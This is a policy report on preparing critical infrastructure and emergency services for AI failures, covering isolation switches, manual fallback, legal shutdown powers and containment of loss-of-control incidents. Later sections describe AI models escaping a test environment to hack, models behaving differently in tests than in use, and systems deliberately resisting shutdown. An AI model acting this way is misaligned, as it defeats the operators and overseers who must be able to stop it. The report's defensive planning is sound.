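This order suits an attack by hackers, who often come in through remote access. It suits a faulty AI model less well, because the first two stages leave the AI running and the third cuts off much more than the AI. The company would do better with an extra switch that staff could use before any of the five stages to disconnect only the AI. In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners advise operators to negotiate contracts that give them control over disabling AI features. They also prefer designs in which the utility pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the control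 network. With such a design, the company can stop sending data and ignore the replies.

After disconnecting the AI, staff might forecast demand from the same weekday last year, adjusted for the weather. If the region needs 4,000 megawatts, an AI forecast that is typically wrong by 2 per cent misses by 80 megawatts, and a manual forecast that is wrong by 5 per cent misses by 200. The company could cover the difference by keeping another 120 megawatts of generation ready, which would cost money but which customers would not notice.

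Replacing the switching advice takes more work. A planner writes out the sequence of breakers, a colleague checks it, and an engineer tests it in a simulation that does not use live data. This might add half an hour, which is a minor delay for planned maintenance but a serious one in a storm with 30 faults.

The company may have to work this way for some time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* guidance, published in 2025, sets operators a target of maintaining critical services for three months in isolation. The American version calls for plans to operate "for weeks to months", according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. Either period would cover the 19 days in June 2026 when Anthropic's most advanced models were unavailable. The Australian guidance names no operator that has reached the target, and says some may struggle at first because of their networks, business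 processes and staffing.

### An AI system inside the boundary

Isolation does much less if the AI runs on the company's own equipment. If the supplier has installed the model on a computer in the control room, all five stages leave it connected to the breakers it advises on or controls. The local copy protects the company from losing an online service, but the company then also needs a way to disconnect the AI inside its own network.

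An electric utility can prepare to disconnect a failed AI by giving it its own section of the control network, with its own isolation point. Engineers would unplug that section, cancel the AI's login and hand its tasks to ordinary automation, such as fixed rules that keep voltage within limits. CISA and its partners recommend that logs identify the AI separately from people and other machines. Engineers can then cancel the AI's login without locking out a colleague, and look up what the AI changed.

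An AI agent that manages the network itself is harder to disconnect. Companies often divide a network using software settings, so that one physical switch behaves like several. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider this kind of separation "minimally effective" and acceptable only as an interim measure. They also warn that an adversary may exploit the automation systems that manage large networks. An AI agent with administrator access could undo a software barrier, perhaps while trying to repair an apparent fault, but it could not plug a cable back in.

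Engineers also need to check that the networks are disconnected. The agencies recommend inspecting the tables that tell routers where to send data, watching traffic, and regularly testing whether each network can reach the other. These checks also help against an AI agent, which could return through a forgotten wireless link.

Disconnecting the AI does not undo its changes, so if it has been altering protection settings for a week, the altered settings stay in place. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to keep offline, tested backups of the software and settings for all vital systems, along with spare equipment in the right places. Engineers have to choose a backup from before the trouble began, but after a silent failure they may not know when that was.

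### When to go back to ordinary software

Like Shelby, CISA and its partners want operators to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. They recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as minimum levels of performance or safety for the AI's outputs. They also want existing safety procedures and incident plans to cover AI failures, including how to bypass or replace the AI.

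A threshold for forecasts is easy to write because the company can compare each forecast with actual demand an hour later. It might go back to its manual forecast whenever the AI is wrong by more than 5 per cent for three hours in a row. Switching advice can't be checked this way, because an operator who follows bad advice may see nothing wrong until the next fault. The company could instead test every recommendation in a simulation first, and stop using the AI after one dangerous suggestion. The agencies also recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including separate voltage readings and their own senses.

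Thresholds cause false alarms, and the agencies advise operators to compare how often these occur with how often real faults do. Suppose the AI fails badly on one day in 1,000, and an alarm catches 90 per cent of those failures but also goes off on 2 per cent of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days it would go off about 21 times, and only about one of those alarms would be real, so staff would soon learn to ignore it.

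One answer is to make the response cheap. If going back to the manual forecast costs only some extra reserve generation, the company can tolerate 20 false alarms in three years, and its staff get some practice each time. Total isolation costs much more, so the company should require stronger evidence before triggering it.

Operators may also need to do without the AI for some time after a real alarm. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a presentation for the technology investor In-Q-Tel, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. It also cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95 per cent of which were unintentional. The sample is old and depends on what reached the news, but it suggests that plans made only for hackers would miss the more common,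 unintentional failures.

### What to quarantine

Engineers can usually reinstall the last working version of an ordinary program, but an AI assistant has more parts that may be at fault. *SoK* proposes that incident teams separately investigate models, prompts, outputs, retrieval sources (the documents an AI system looks things up in) and tool permissions, and quarantine or roll back each where necessary.

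One of the survey's examples resembles the power company's situation. A transmission operator uses a supplier's assistant that draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes about the grid. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools may then reuse the false information.

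Replacing the model would not help, because the new model would read the same altered manual. The team could start by removing the assistant's ability to act, which limits further harm whatever the cause. The team could then freeze the documents and keep a copy as evidence, compare them with an older version, and search for decisions and tools that relied on the bad advice. The supplier may have to check the model, because customers often cannot see inside it.

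*SoK* also proposes judging a response by the time from the first unsafe behaviour until staff confirm they have contained it. This includes the time spent deciding whether an alert is real and finding someone who can approve disconnecting the system. If software detects a fault in two seconds and approval takes 40 minutes, a faster detector would save at most two seconds.

All of this is more a research agenda than a tested method, and the survey describes response playbooks for AI incidents as still at an early stage. Its advice on prevention is easier to follow today. If an AI system can only read data, engineers have far less to undo when it fails.

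### Choosing whom to serve

An isolated utility may not be able to supply everyone, so its plan for degraded mode sets out beforehand who will go without. The *CI Fortify* service target for critical customers might be a number of megawatts or gallons of water a day. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the American guidance gives nearby military bases as an example of such customers. Dispatch centres, telephone exchanges and fuel depots should not assume that they are on their utility's list of critical customers.

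Electricity companies match demand to supply by load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers so that the whole grid does not collapse. Suppose an isolated region normally uses 1,000 megawatts but can generate only 600. Critical customers need 150, which leaves 450 for the other customers, who normally use 850. If the company rotates the cuts, each ordinary district gets power for about 13 hours a day.

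In practice the remaining districts will have power for fewer hours, because a dispatch centre usually shares its line with houses and shops. If the lines that serve critical customers carry 300 megawatts in total, the remaining districts share 300 megawatts but need 700, so they have power for only about ten hours a day.

The timing of the power cuts also affects responders. A district that gets 13 hours of power a day goes without for 11. If those 11 hours come all at once, phone masts with eight-hour batteries stop working for the last three. Two cuts of five and a half hours would keep the masts running, provided the batteries can recharge in between. The power company can plan for this only if the phone company has told it how long the batteries last.

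Acting CISA director Nick Andersen told reporters that energy and transport operators can prioritize some customers when capacity is short, but that water systems are not designed to do this. A hospital may therefore need its own tank to have water during a failure.

Dispatch centres ration by call triage, which means sorting calls by urgency. In the earlier example, a dispatcher working on paper can handle 12 incidents an hour when 16 arrive. If four of the 16 are life-threatening and six more are urgent, the dispatcher handles those ten first and has time for two of the others. The remaining four wait or get advice by phone. The centre can set a target for this before any failure, for example that an ambulance sets off to every urgent case within three minutes, with no promise for the rest. The sorting has to work without the AI, because a faulty model that ranked calls wrongly would make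 urgent callers wait.

### Stop, hold or continue

Equipment that takes instructions from an AI system needs a rule for what to do when the instructions end. It can stop, hold its last setting or continue under simpler rules. The right choice depends on how quickly each one becomes dangerous. The following examples are illustrative:

| Equipment that loses its AI | Sensible first response | Why |
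|---|---|---|
| Crane moving a container | Stop | The load is dangerous only while it moves |
| Breaker on a healthy power line | Hold | Opening it would cut off customers for no reason |
| Generator that follows demand | Continue with ordinary automatic control | Demand changes within seconds, so a fixed output soon becomes wrong |
| Filter that blocks suspicious phone calls | Continue, but let every emergency call through | A hoax call does less harm than a blocked cardiac arrest |
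| Driverless car at a dark traffic light | Continue to the kerb, then stop | A car that stops in the junction may block an ambulance |

Stopping is often the default because it seems cautious, but San Francisco's blackout showed how much harm stationary vehicles can do.

A similar problem arises when the AI still works but people lose their connection to it. Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, point out that many AI systems then halt, wait for a person or follow preset rules. In their example, a port loses its connection to its remote supervisors while several container ships are on the way. The ships queue if the AI waits, but if it keeps to the old schedule, it ignores worsening weather and any ship that needs to dock in an emergency. They argue for AI that can take control temporarily, record how certain it was of each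 decision, and return control gradually once the connection is restored.

They have not tested this research proposal. It is reasonable when a storm has cut the cable, but dangerous when the AI caused the loss of contact, because the faulty system would then be in charge. CISA and its partners instead advise limiting AI control of physical equipment without a person involved. A port could perhaps let the AI take over only if a separate device confirms that the AI did not cause the lost connection, and then only for a short list of actions, such as sending ships to an anchorage.

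### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

Ukraine had to restore power to about 225,000 customers after hackers attacked three regional electricity distributors within 30 minutes of each other on 23 December 2015. The hackers used the distributors' own control software to open breakers at dozens of substations. This account comes from *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), published by SANS, a cyber security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information.

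The attackers also targeted the tools needed for recovery. They erased computers, ruined devices that connected control rooms to substations, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. In one case they flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, so customers could not report outages.

Insurance Journal (2016) reported that operators switched to manual operation, in effect disconnecting infected workstations and servers from the grid. Power came back within six hours, and crews could work by hand because the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, according to Behr and Sobczak (2016) in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*. But two months later, the distributors were still running their networks under constraints.

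On 17 December 2016 another attack disconnected a substation belonging to Ukrenergo. The company switched to manual operation and began restoring power in 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018). This doesn't necessarily show progress since the earlier attack, because restoring a single substation is a much smaller job and the 30 minutes covers only the time until restoration began.

Of the recorded emergencies, the 2015 attack is the closest to an AI agent misusing a power company's controls. SANS and E-ISAC stress that the attackers opened the breakers by operating the control software directly, not with malware. An AI system with a login could do the same. Hand operation worked because crews could work the switches without the software. A substation without hand controls would not have that option, and an AI agent that kept reopening breakers remotely could undo the crews' work until someone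 disconnected it.

SANS and E-ISAC recommend rehearsing how to cut off remote access quickly. They also suggest two measures modeled on how engineers protect a strained grid. In a "cyber load shed", a company disconnects computers and network links it can do without. In "cyber conservative operations", it halts all planned and unplanned changes. During an AI failure, a ban on changes would also make the log easier to read, because any new change would probably come from the AI.

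### Restoring a grid without control-room software

The Ukrainian outages were small and short. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2017) worked with NERC to study how eight American companies, all volunteers, would restore power after a large blackout without SCADA, the software that shows operators the state of the grid and lets them switch equipment remotely. All eight said they could do it, but more slowly.

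A few power stations can start without electricity from outside. They energise a chain of lines to larger stations, which then start, and operators reconnect customers a few at a time. This produces several islands of working grid, which engineers later join. Operators normally do much of the switching from control-room screens.

Without screens, companies would send people to substations to report voltages and follow spoken instructions for switching equipment. Some would have "pinners" in the control room mark live lines with pins or colours on a paper diagram. Others would track each island's generation on a spreadsheet, and engineers would try the next step in a simulation that needs no live data. Frequency control does not depend on the control room, because power station staff do it from their own equipment.

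People expected trouble getting to the substations, and one company had arranged helicopters in case roads were blocked. Substations generally had no food or drinking water for a long stay. One participant pointed out that fuel trucks need working pumps to fill up and may be parked behind electric garage doors.

Power for the substations' own equipment is a bigger problem. All the substations had batteries, which typically lasted at least eight hours, but all eight companies estimated that full restoration after a widespread blackout could take more than a day, and longer without SCADA. A substation near the end of the restoration sequence might run out of battery power before anyone reached it. Some companies had put generators at their most important sites, and FERC recommended that others review their backup power.

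The companies would also depend much more on voice communication. All of them worried that public mobile networks would be overloaded, and those that used wireless links to field crews owned the equipment themselves. Some had satellite phones but feared that too many people would try to use them at once. If the control room could not get through, staff at one company's starter power station would start their generator without orders, but would wait for instructions before connecting it. Other organisations could make similar agreements, which save time at little risk.

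The companies would keep the islands apart if nobody knew whether the cause of the SCADA failure was still present. A second failure would then black out one island instead of the whole region. This would also be a good precaution against a faulty AI system, since engineers could reconnect the AI in one island and watch it for a few days while the others ran without it. Separate islands cannot share spare generation, though, so each is easier to destabilize.

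Working by hand gets harder as the grid recovers. In the early stages, operators can compare readings with earlier simulations, but once they connect large islands of the grid to each other, they increasingly need software that analyses the whole network in real time. Paper and pins could work fairly well for restoring power to a town but poorly for running a country's grid for three months.

The study is encouraging, but its evidence is limited. FERC chose companies it considered competent, many of which had been through hurricanes or blackouts, and relied on their descriptions of what they would do. Most had never included the loss of SCADA in their restoration training. The study is also nine years old, and a company that has since handed forecasting and fault-finding to AI may have fewer people to send.

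Staffing a substation around the clock with one person per 12-hour shift takes 14 shifts a week. For 50 substations that is 700 shifts, or 140 people working five shifts each. A company could probably find them for two days, but for three months it would need them to stop all their other work.

### Cost, connected sites and self-inflicted outages

Separate cables, duplicate servers and spare equipment cost money, and a utility may never use them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept that the work takes time and resources, but say that each step brings some benefit. The directorate adds in its 2025 guidance that a company able to run in isolation will also cope better with bad weather. Neither document gives a price or says who should pay. A small utility could begin with the off switch for its AI services, which is probably among the cheapest measures. CISA has begun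 pilot assessments of American operators, but help may be slow to arrive. Its regional offices, which will do much of this work, have lost staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Some services cannot disconnect completely. A dispatch centre can cut off its AI transcription service, but if it disconnected from the phone network it would receive no calls. For services that must face the internet or run across many sites, the agencies recommend stronger protection at the boundary and the ability to rebuild quickly. Some links can also stay open in one direction through a data diode, a device that lets data out but not in. A power company could use one to keep sending measurements to an AI service, while staff read the service's advice on a separate computer. Badly installed diodes can disrupt operations, so the agencies recommend expert help.

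The strongest objection to disconnecting is that it can cause the outage it is supposed to prevent. In 2021, after hackers broke into its office computers, Colonial Pipeline shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States as a precaution. The shutdown left the East Coast short of fuel for a week, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, and ambulances and backup generators run on that fuel.

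Colonial shut down its pipeline, whereas isolation is meant to keep a service running. The directorate treats the case as a warning about how closely office and control systems depend on each other. If the company had practised running the pipeline without its office systems, it might have had a better option. But an untested isolation plan could also end in a shutdown, for example if the control systems turn out to need a password server on the disconnected network. Testing is also risky, so it is better done on a mild night when demand is low and crews are standing by.

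Isolation also becomes more dangerous over time. The agencies warn that isolated systems miss security updates and that outsiders can see less of what is happening to them. Staff have to transfer files on memory sticks, which may contain malware, and the computer that scans the sticks may be out of date. After three months, the company would have to reconnect machines with known flaws to a network where hackers may have been waiting, so it needs a way to update them first.

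## Emergency plans and the legal power to act

An operator can shut down its own AI system, but the decision may pass to a government if the system belongs to somebody else or if shutting it down would cut off other people's phone service or electricity. Laws and emergency plans determine who can declare an emergency, who can order a system shut down and who must be told. Governments wrote most of these laws and plans for storms, epidemics and cyberattacks.

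### Who can declare, order and report

| Place | Who declares an emergency | Who can order an AI system off | Who must hear about the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Governments from county level up. The State Council, the national cabinet, directs the largest responses | The government in charge of the response | Operators of vital networks tell their regulator and the police within an hour of a serious incident |
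| Australia | State governments, or the Governor-General for a national emergency | The home affairs minister can authorise directions to infrastructure operators | Operators tell the Australian Signals Directorate within 12 hours of a cyber incident with a significant impact |
| United States | Governors and the President | No single official | Phone carriers tell dispatch centres within 30 minutes of discovering an outage that might affect 911 |
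| London | Any emergency service can declare a major incident. The King, on ministers' advice, can make emergency regulations | Ministers, using those regulations | Operators of essential services tell their regulator within 72 hours |

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among hazards that need "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a separate guide to responding to AI security incidents. The guide sorts them into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

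The committee's guide is for companies that offer generative AI, so it would be more useful to a company whose chatbot had been tampered with than to an ambulance service that had bought the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and security breaches. They want developers to commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. They compare this approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

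Chinese officials would probably rely on the general Emergency Response Law to handle an AI failure in a power grid. It lets the responsible government stop people from using equipment or facilities and halt work that might spread the harm. The Cybersecurity Law also allows the State Council to restrict communications in a particular area during a serious threat to public security.

In Australia, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act lets the government direct a power or phone company to act, for example by disconnecting a system, if the company cannot or will not deal with a serious incident itself. Parliament extended this power in 2024 to hazards other than cyberattacks. The Act's 12-hour reporting duty is narrower because it covers only cyber incidents, which the Act defines in terms of unauthorised access, changes or interference. If an AI agent with a valid login opens the wrong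 breaker, the company could argue that the action was authorised and the duty would not apply.

Policy researchers have proposed that Australia add an AI crisis plan to its plans for other hazards. Such a plan could close that reporting gap and name the minister in charge, since responsibility for a faulty AI system in a phone network might fall to home affairs, communications or industry.

### Federal powers in the United States

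Under the Stafford Act, the US President can declare an emergency whenever states need federal help to save lives. A "major disaster" declaration, which makes more aid available, requires a natural catastrophe or a fire, flood or explosion. A long phone outage caused by an AI system would probably count only as an emergency.

The energy secretary can order power companies to protect the grid once the President declares a grid security emergency. The law limits such emergencies to physical attacks, malicious electronic attacks, electromagnetic pulses and geomagnetic storms, so an AI system that damages the grid by mistake does not qualify. The secretary can also issue orders during an electricity shortage, whatever its cause, but these orders mainly concern who generates power and who receives it. The export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 would do little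 about a copy already running inside a utility.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a government trying to catch up with the few companies that hold most of the technical expertise. CNAS wants officials to write contingency plans for AI scenarios, so that they can act quickly, and to review each incident afterwards. It also recommends that AI companies help update CISA's incident playbooks and join regular exercises. It opposes heavy regulation, and argues that a practised response would stop one accident from causing a panic that sets back American AI. These recommendations would mostly introduce people to each other before they have to work together, and dispatch centres and utility crews should be included.

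The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that the government designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector. It argues that existing frameworks do not manage risks across the whole industry, and that a designation would bring established ways of coordinating. Other sectors each have a lead federal agency, so a utility might at least know whom to contact when an AI product is causing problems, but the designation alone would not give anyone the power to switch the product off.

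Much of the other work in Washington focuses on attackers who use AI. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants before publishing *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* in November 2026. The paper makes 18 recommendations and calls for the ability to keep physical services running to become a central aim of AI security policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *100 Days Later* (2026) announces that recommendations on AI-related cyber disruption of life-saving services will follow on 9 December. Preparing for attacks also helps with accidents, but a company looking for an intruder may take longer to suspect its own software.

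### London's risk register

London Resilience's *London Risk Register* (2025) separates acute risks, which may need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which gradually weaken the economy or security and mainly need policy changes. AI appears only in an appendix, in a national list of 26 chronic risks. According to its entry, it is becoming harder to anticipate how people will use AI or to ensure that they use it safely. The list also includes dependence on a small number of global technology firms.

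An AI failure could cause several of the acute risks. One is a week-long loss of phone and internet service for about a million customers, a risk whose assessment the London Fire Brigade leads. Another is a national blackout, in which restarting the grid takes up to five days and disruption continues for up to 14. London has frameworks for both, and responders could use them whatever the cause.

Acute risks in the register have a lead organisation, a worst-case scenario, scores for likelihood and impact, and a list of plans, while chronic risks have only a short description. London Resilience therefore has no scenario in which the phones work but calls go to the wrong place. In its phone outage scenario, the service fails completely, so nobody has to notice a subtle fault.

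The national government also treats AI as a chronic risk in its 2025 National Risk Register, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by a Cabinet Office minister (Jarvis, 2026). The science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

British ministers disagree with some outside experts about whether they need new powers. *Preparing for AI emergencies*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a report by the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, describes a proposal for a UK AI bill that would let ministers obtain information from AI companies, direct what the companies do, and restrict access to models during a crisis. The AI minister's position is that the national testing body needs no more statutory powers, because the government can regulate quickly if things go wrong (Hersey, 2026, *How AI sovereignty has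 eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*).

The minister has a point, since the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already allows emergency regulations when an event, whatever its cause, threatens serious harm by disrupting energy, communications or health services. But ministers must show that existing law is not enough, and the regulations may be hard to enforce against a developer abroad. The power to demand information is also most useful before an emergency, because a minister who learns that a model is dangerous needs to already know which utilities run it.

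### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for AI in infrastructure, but the main ones do not yet apply. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI that sorts emergency calls or decides which callers get an ambulance first is also high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

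When the Act's requirements apply, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, will have to design it so that a person can override or stop it. The Act mentions a "stop" button or similar procedure that stops the system in a safe state. The deployer, such as a utility, will have to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. A utility would arguably not meet that standard if its night-shift engineer had to call a manager before pressing the button.

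The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers can achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but they could also comply in another way. The rule applies to the AI system, so a spare copy of the same model might satisfy it even if the dispatch centre still had no way to work without AI. Separate EU rules on network security require operators of essential services to plan for continuity.

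The provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to the national authority within two days of learning of it, a death within ten days, and most other serious incidents within 15. A utility that discovers the incident must tell the provider first, then the authority. Under the network security rules, the utility must also send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. The warning must indicate whether the cause may be malicious, but it doesn't have to indicate whether an AI system may be the cause.

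Some AI that could harm responders falls outside the high-risk rules. The Act's explanatory preface excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so software that blocks suspicious network traffic would not count as a safety component, even if it blocked emergency calls by mistake. A demand forecast might also fall outside the rules if its failure would not directly endanger anyone. Most systems already in use when the rules start will be covered only if their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

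Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had separate duties. A voluntary code helps the developers of the most powerful models show that they comply. Zhang and colleagues note that the code includes the same two-day limit for reporting serious disruption of infrastructure, and a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report early.

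Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the explicit power to ask a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and to fine a developer that refuses. Using this power could itself create an emergency if utilities depend on the model.

### State laws in the United States

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects computing from government restriction, but one section covers critical infrastructure that an AI system controls wholly or partly. The deployer must write a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, such as NIST's. A plan the company has already prepared under federal requirements also meets this obligation.

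The enacted section of the Montana bill requires a utility to write a policy, although discussion of the bill often mentioned shutdowns. The section does not require the utility to be able to switch off the AI system, practise doing so or tell a dispatch centre when the system fails. A careful utility would cover all of this in its policy, but a much thinner policy could also comply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, links AI developers to emergency responders by requiring developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a public safety agency, within 24 hours. A 2024 state law also requires the office to analyse the risks that generative AI poses to critical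 infrastructure. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

These state laws apply to the companies that train the models. They usually would not cover a firm that builds dispatch software on another company's model, and the model's developer may never learn that an ambulance went to the wrong address. The reporting deadlines are also long for an emergency. A phone mast with eight hours of battery would run out of power well before California's 24-hour deadline. Reports on these timescales mostly help officials prepare for the next failure. The American rule that gives phone carriers 30 minutes to alert dispatch centres is more useful during an emergency, and it applies whether an AI system, a storm or a technician's error caused the outage.

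### One plan for everything

Many emergency planners favour all-hazards planning, in which one plan deals with the consequences that many causes share. For example, a dispatcher whose screen has gone blank needs paper cards, a radio and extra colleagues, whatever caused the failure.

The best argument for this approach is that people seldom know the cause when they need the plan. Rogers took about 14 hours to find out why its network had collapsed, and the companies behind the American air traffic halt in November 2026 were still disputing the cause weeks later. Staff could not use a plan that began "if an AI system has failed" when they needed it most. Legal evidence also supports this approach. The American grid emergency law has a gap because it specifies causes, and a special law for AI would create another boundary for lawyers to dispute.

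Planning time is also scarce. An ambulance service with two planners can keep one plan up to date and practise it, but probably not ten. A drill with paper cards prepares staff for ransomware, floods and AI failures. AI products also change within months, so a detailed plan for one could be out of date before the agency had trained anyone to use it. No recorded AI failure has yet disabled a region's emergency services, so writing an AI plan would take time away from preparing for hazards that have.

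The case for separate AI plans is that all-hazards plans may not suit AI failures, for four reasons. An all-hazards plan starts when somebody notices a loss, so a silent failure may never trigger it. It often relies on help from neighbours, who may have bought the same AI product. It assumes that the damage stops when an event such as a storm ends, but an AI system may keep changing settings while crews repair them. It also assumes that the operator's engineers can understand the fault, but the developer may be the only one able to examine the model.

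Each feature calls for an instruction that a general plan is unlikely to contain. The agency needs to know which outputs to test, which neighbours use a different product, when to disconnect the AI before starting repairs, and whom to call at the developer outside working hours. In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no shared way for governments and companies to analyse the risk. They recommend escalation procedures that AI developers practise regularly, and channels through which developers' employees can report concerns.

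Pendleton and colleagues also argue that operators should make AI resilient now, before changing course becomes too difficult and expensive. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since, and Pendleton and colleagues see the same pattern with AI. On this view, operators that wait for a serious accident before writing an AI plan will be writing it when their systems are hardest to change.

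Defenders of all-hazards planning can reply that none of the four features is unique to AI, so planners should add these problems to the general plan. The 2025 Optus failure was nearly silent, CrowdStrike's faulty update hit neighbouring hospitals on the same morning, and hackers also keep acting while engineers work. This is a good reply for most of the features, but it is weaker for the decision to switch a system back on. After an ordinary software fault, engineers can usually identify the bad code and test the repair. Somani and colleagues point out that AI models may behave differently in tests than in use, so a model that passes every test could still fail when it returns to service.

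The disagreement is easier to settle one job at a time, by asking whether the person doing it would act differently if they knew AI was the cause. Dispatchers mostly would not, so a dispatch centre probably needs only its general plan and a page on checking outputs, switching off AI tools and contacting suppliers. Phone companies and ministers would act very differently, so they need separate plans for AI incidents. A phone company has to cut off the AI's access before repairing its network, and ministers may need to give orders to an AI developer.

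The guidance in London's register suggests that planners consider a specific plan for risks they rate "very high" and at least generic planning for those they rate "high". A national blackout is rated "very high" and a week-long phone outage "high". AI is listed as a chronic risk and has no rating, so planners cannot use the guidance to decide whether it needs a specific plan. Scoring a worst-case AI scenario would at least give them a rating to debate.

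### When containment cuts off responders

If an AI system is out of control and spreading, stopping it may mean shutting down data centres, networks or power that both it and emergency responders use.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for this decision. It covers only incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which is narrower than what most people would mean by "loss of control". Under the framework, authorities contain an AI system by cutting off whatever it needs to keep running, which may include data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. The paper lists these roughly from least to most harmful to everyone else if shut down, with electricity last. The framework has three classes of response, which the last column of this table applies to responders.

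| Class | What authorities shut down | Likely effect on responders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI systems at a single site | Little, unless a dispatch or utility product runs there |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, autonomous machines | Emergency calls, dispatch software and data links may fail across a region |
| 2 | Power or production on a wide scale | Only equipment with its own batteries, generators and fuel still works |

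Gruetzemacher also recommends different responses to accidental loss of control and to AI systems that deliberately resist. In an accident, several AI systems may interact too fast for people to intervene, as trading programs have done in financial markets, though none is trying to escape. For these cases he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that trip at a set threshold and reset quickly. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have them. If an AI system is deliberately resisting, he recommends steps of increasing severity, each needing approval from a higher level. Authorities would keep each step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

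Experts disagree about when or whether the second kind, active loss of control, will become a significant risk, according to the House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British parliament. But it is no longer purely hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised internet access and used it for hacking. CNAS described this as the first publicly known incident of its kind.

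### How much harm justifies a shutdown

Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities should use a class of containment only when the incident's damage is about as large as the damage the containment would cause. Suppose, for example, that a phone network carries 100 emergency calls an hour and an AI system inside it is blocking one in ten. Engineers can remove the AI only by shutting down the network for six hours. The shutdown would lose 600 calls, while leaving the AI alone would lose ten an hour. The shutdown is therefore worthwhile only if the fault would otherwise last more than 60 hours.

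Now suppose that other carriers can pick up nine in ten of the calls during the shutdown. The shutdown then loses only 60 calls, and is worthwhile if the fault would otherwise last more than six hours. The danger from the AI is the same in both cases, but the better fallback lets engineers act much sooner. Gruetzemacher argues similarly that a society's leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know people will survive it, so spending on resilience also makes containment more credible. He prioritizes food, medical supplies and power. Emergency communications would fit well alongside them.

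Uncertainty about whether the shutdown will work has the opposite effect. If the engineers think it has only an even chance of removing the fault, the 60 hours in the first case become about 114. But if the AI system might spread to other networks, waiting could do far more harm than the loss of ten calls an hour. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. A minister would have to weigh definite harm to callers tonight against a larger harm that may never happen, probably with poor information about both.

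Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover how to detect an incident or verify what is happening, which he acknowledges is a major limitation. These may be the hardest tasks for responders, because the most extreme shutdowns would require very high confidence that the threat is real, and he doubts that anyone could get it quickly. He also accepts that the boundaries between his classes are unclear and that the framework would need much more work before anyone could use it.

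Two of his suggestions would need changes before a utility could adopt them. He wants a circuit breaker to disconnect by default if someone tampers with it. That is sensible if the breaker cuts only an AI system's access to equipment, but dangerous if it also cuts the service, because callers still need the phone network after its AI is disconnected. He also suggests that shutdown might have to happen by default if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. But an ordinary storm can also cut off a control room, and a power company that shut down whenever its control room was unreachable could cause a blackout because of a broken phone line.

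### What governments would have to agree beforehand

A government would first have to decide who gives the order, and who gives it if that person cannot be reached. American law could make the order difficult to give. The Communications Act lets the President close radio stations, arguably including mobile masts, in a proclaimed national emergency, but it allows the closure of wired networks only in a war or under the threat of one. Montana's act allows the state to restrict computing only when the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. An order to stop a dangerous AI system would probably pass that test, but a company could challenge it in court, and a data centre might keep running while the court decided.

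The government would also need a list of what must stay on. Dispatch centres may not know which data centre hosts their software or which building contains their carrier's core equipment. If AI models run in the same building, shutting down the whole site would also disable dispatch. The owner could fit separate switches for the machines that run AI, but someone would have to request them before an incident. International agreement matters too, since the data centre may be in another country.

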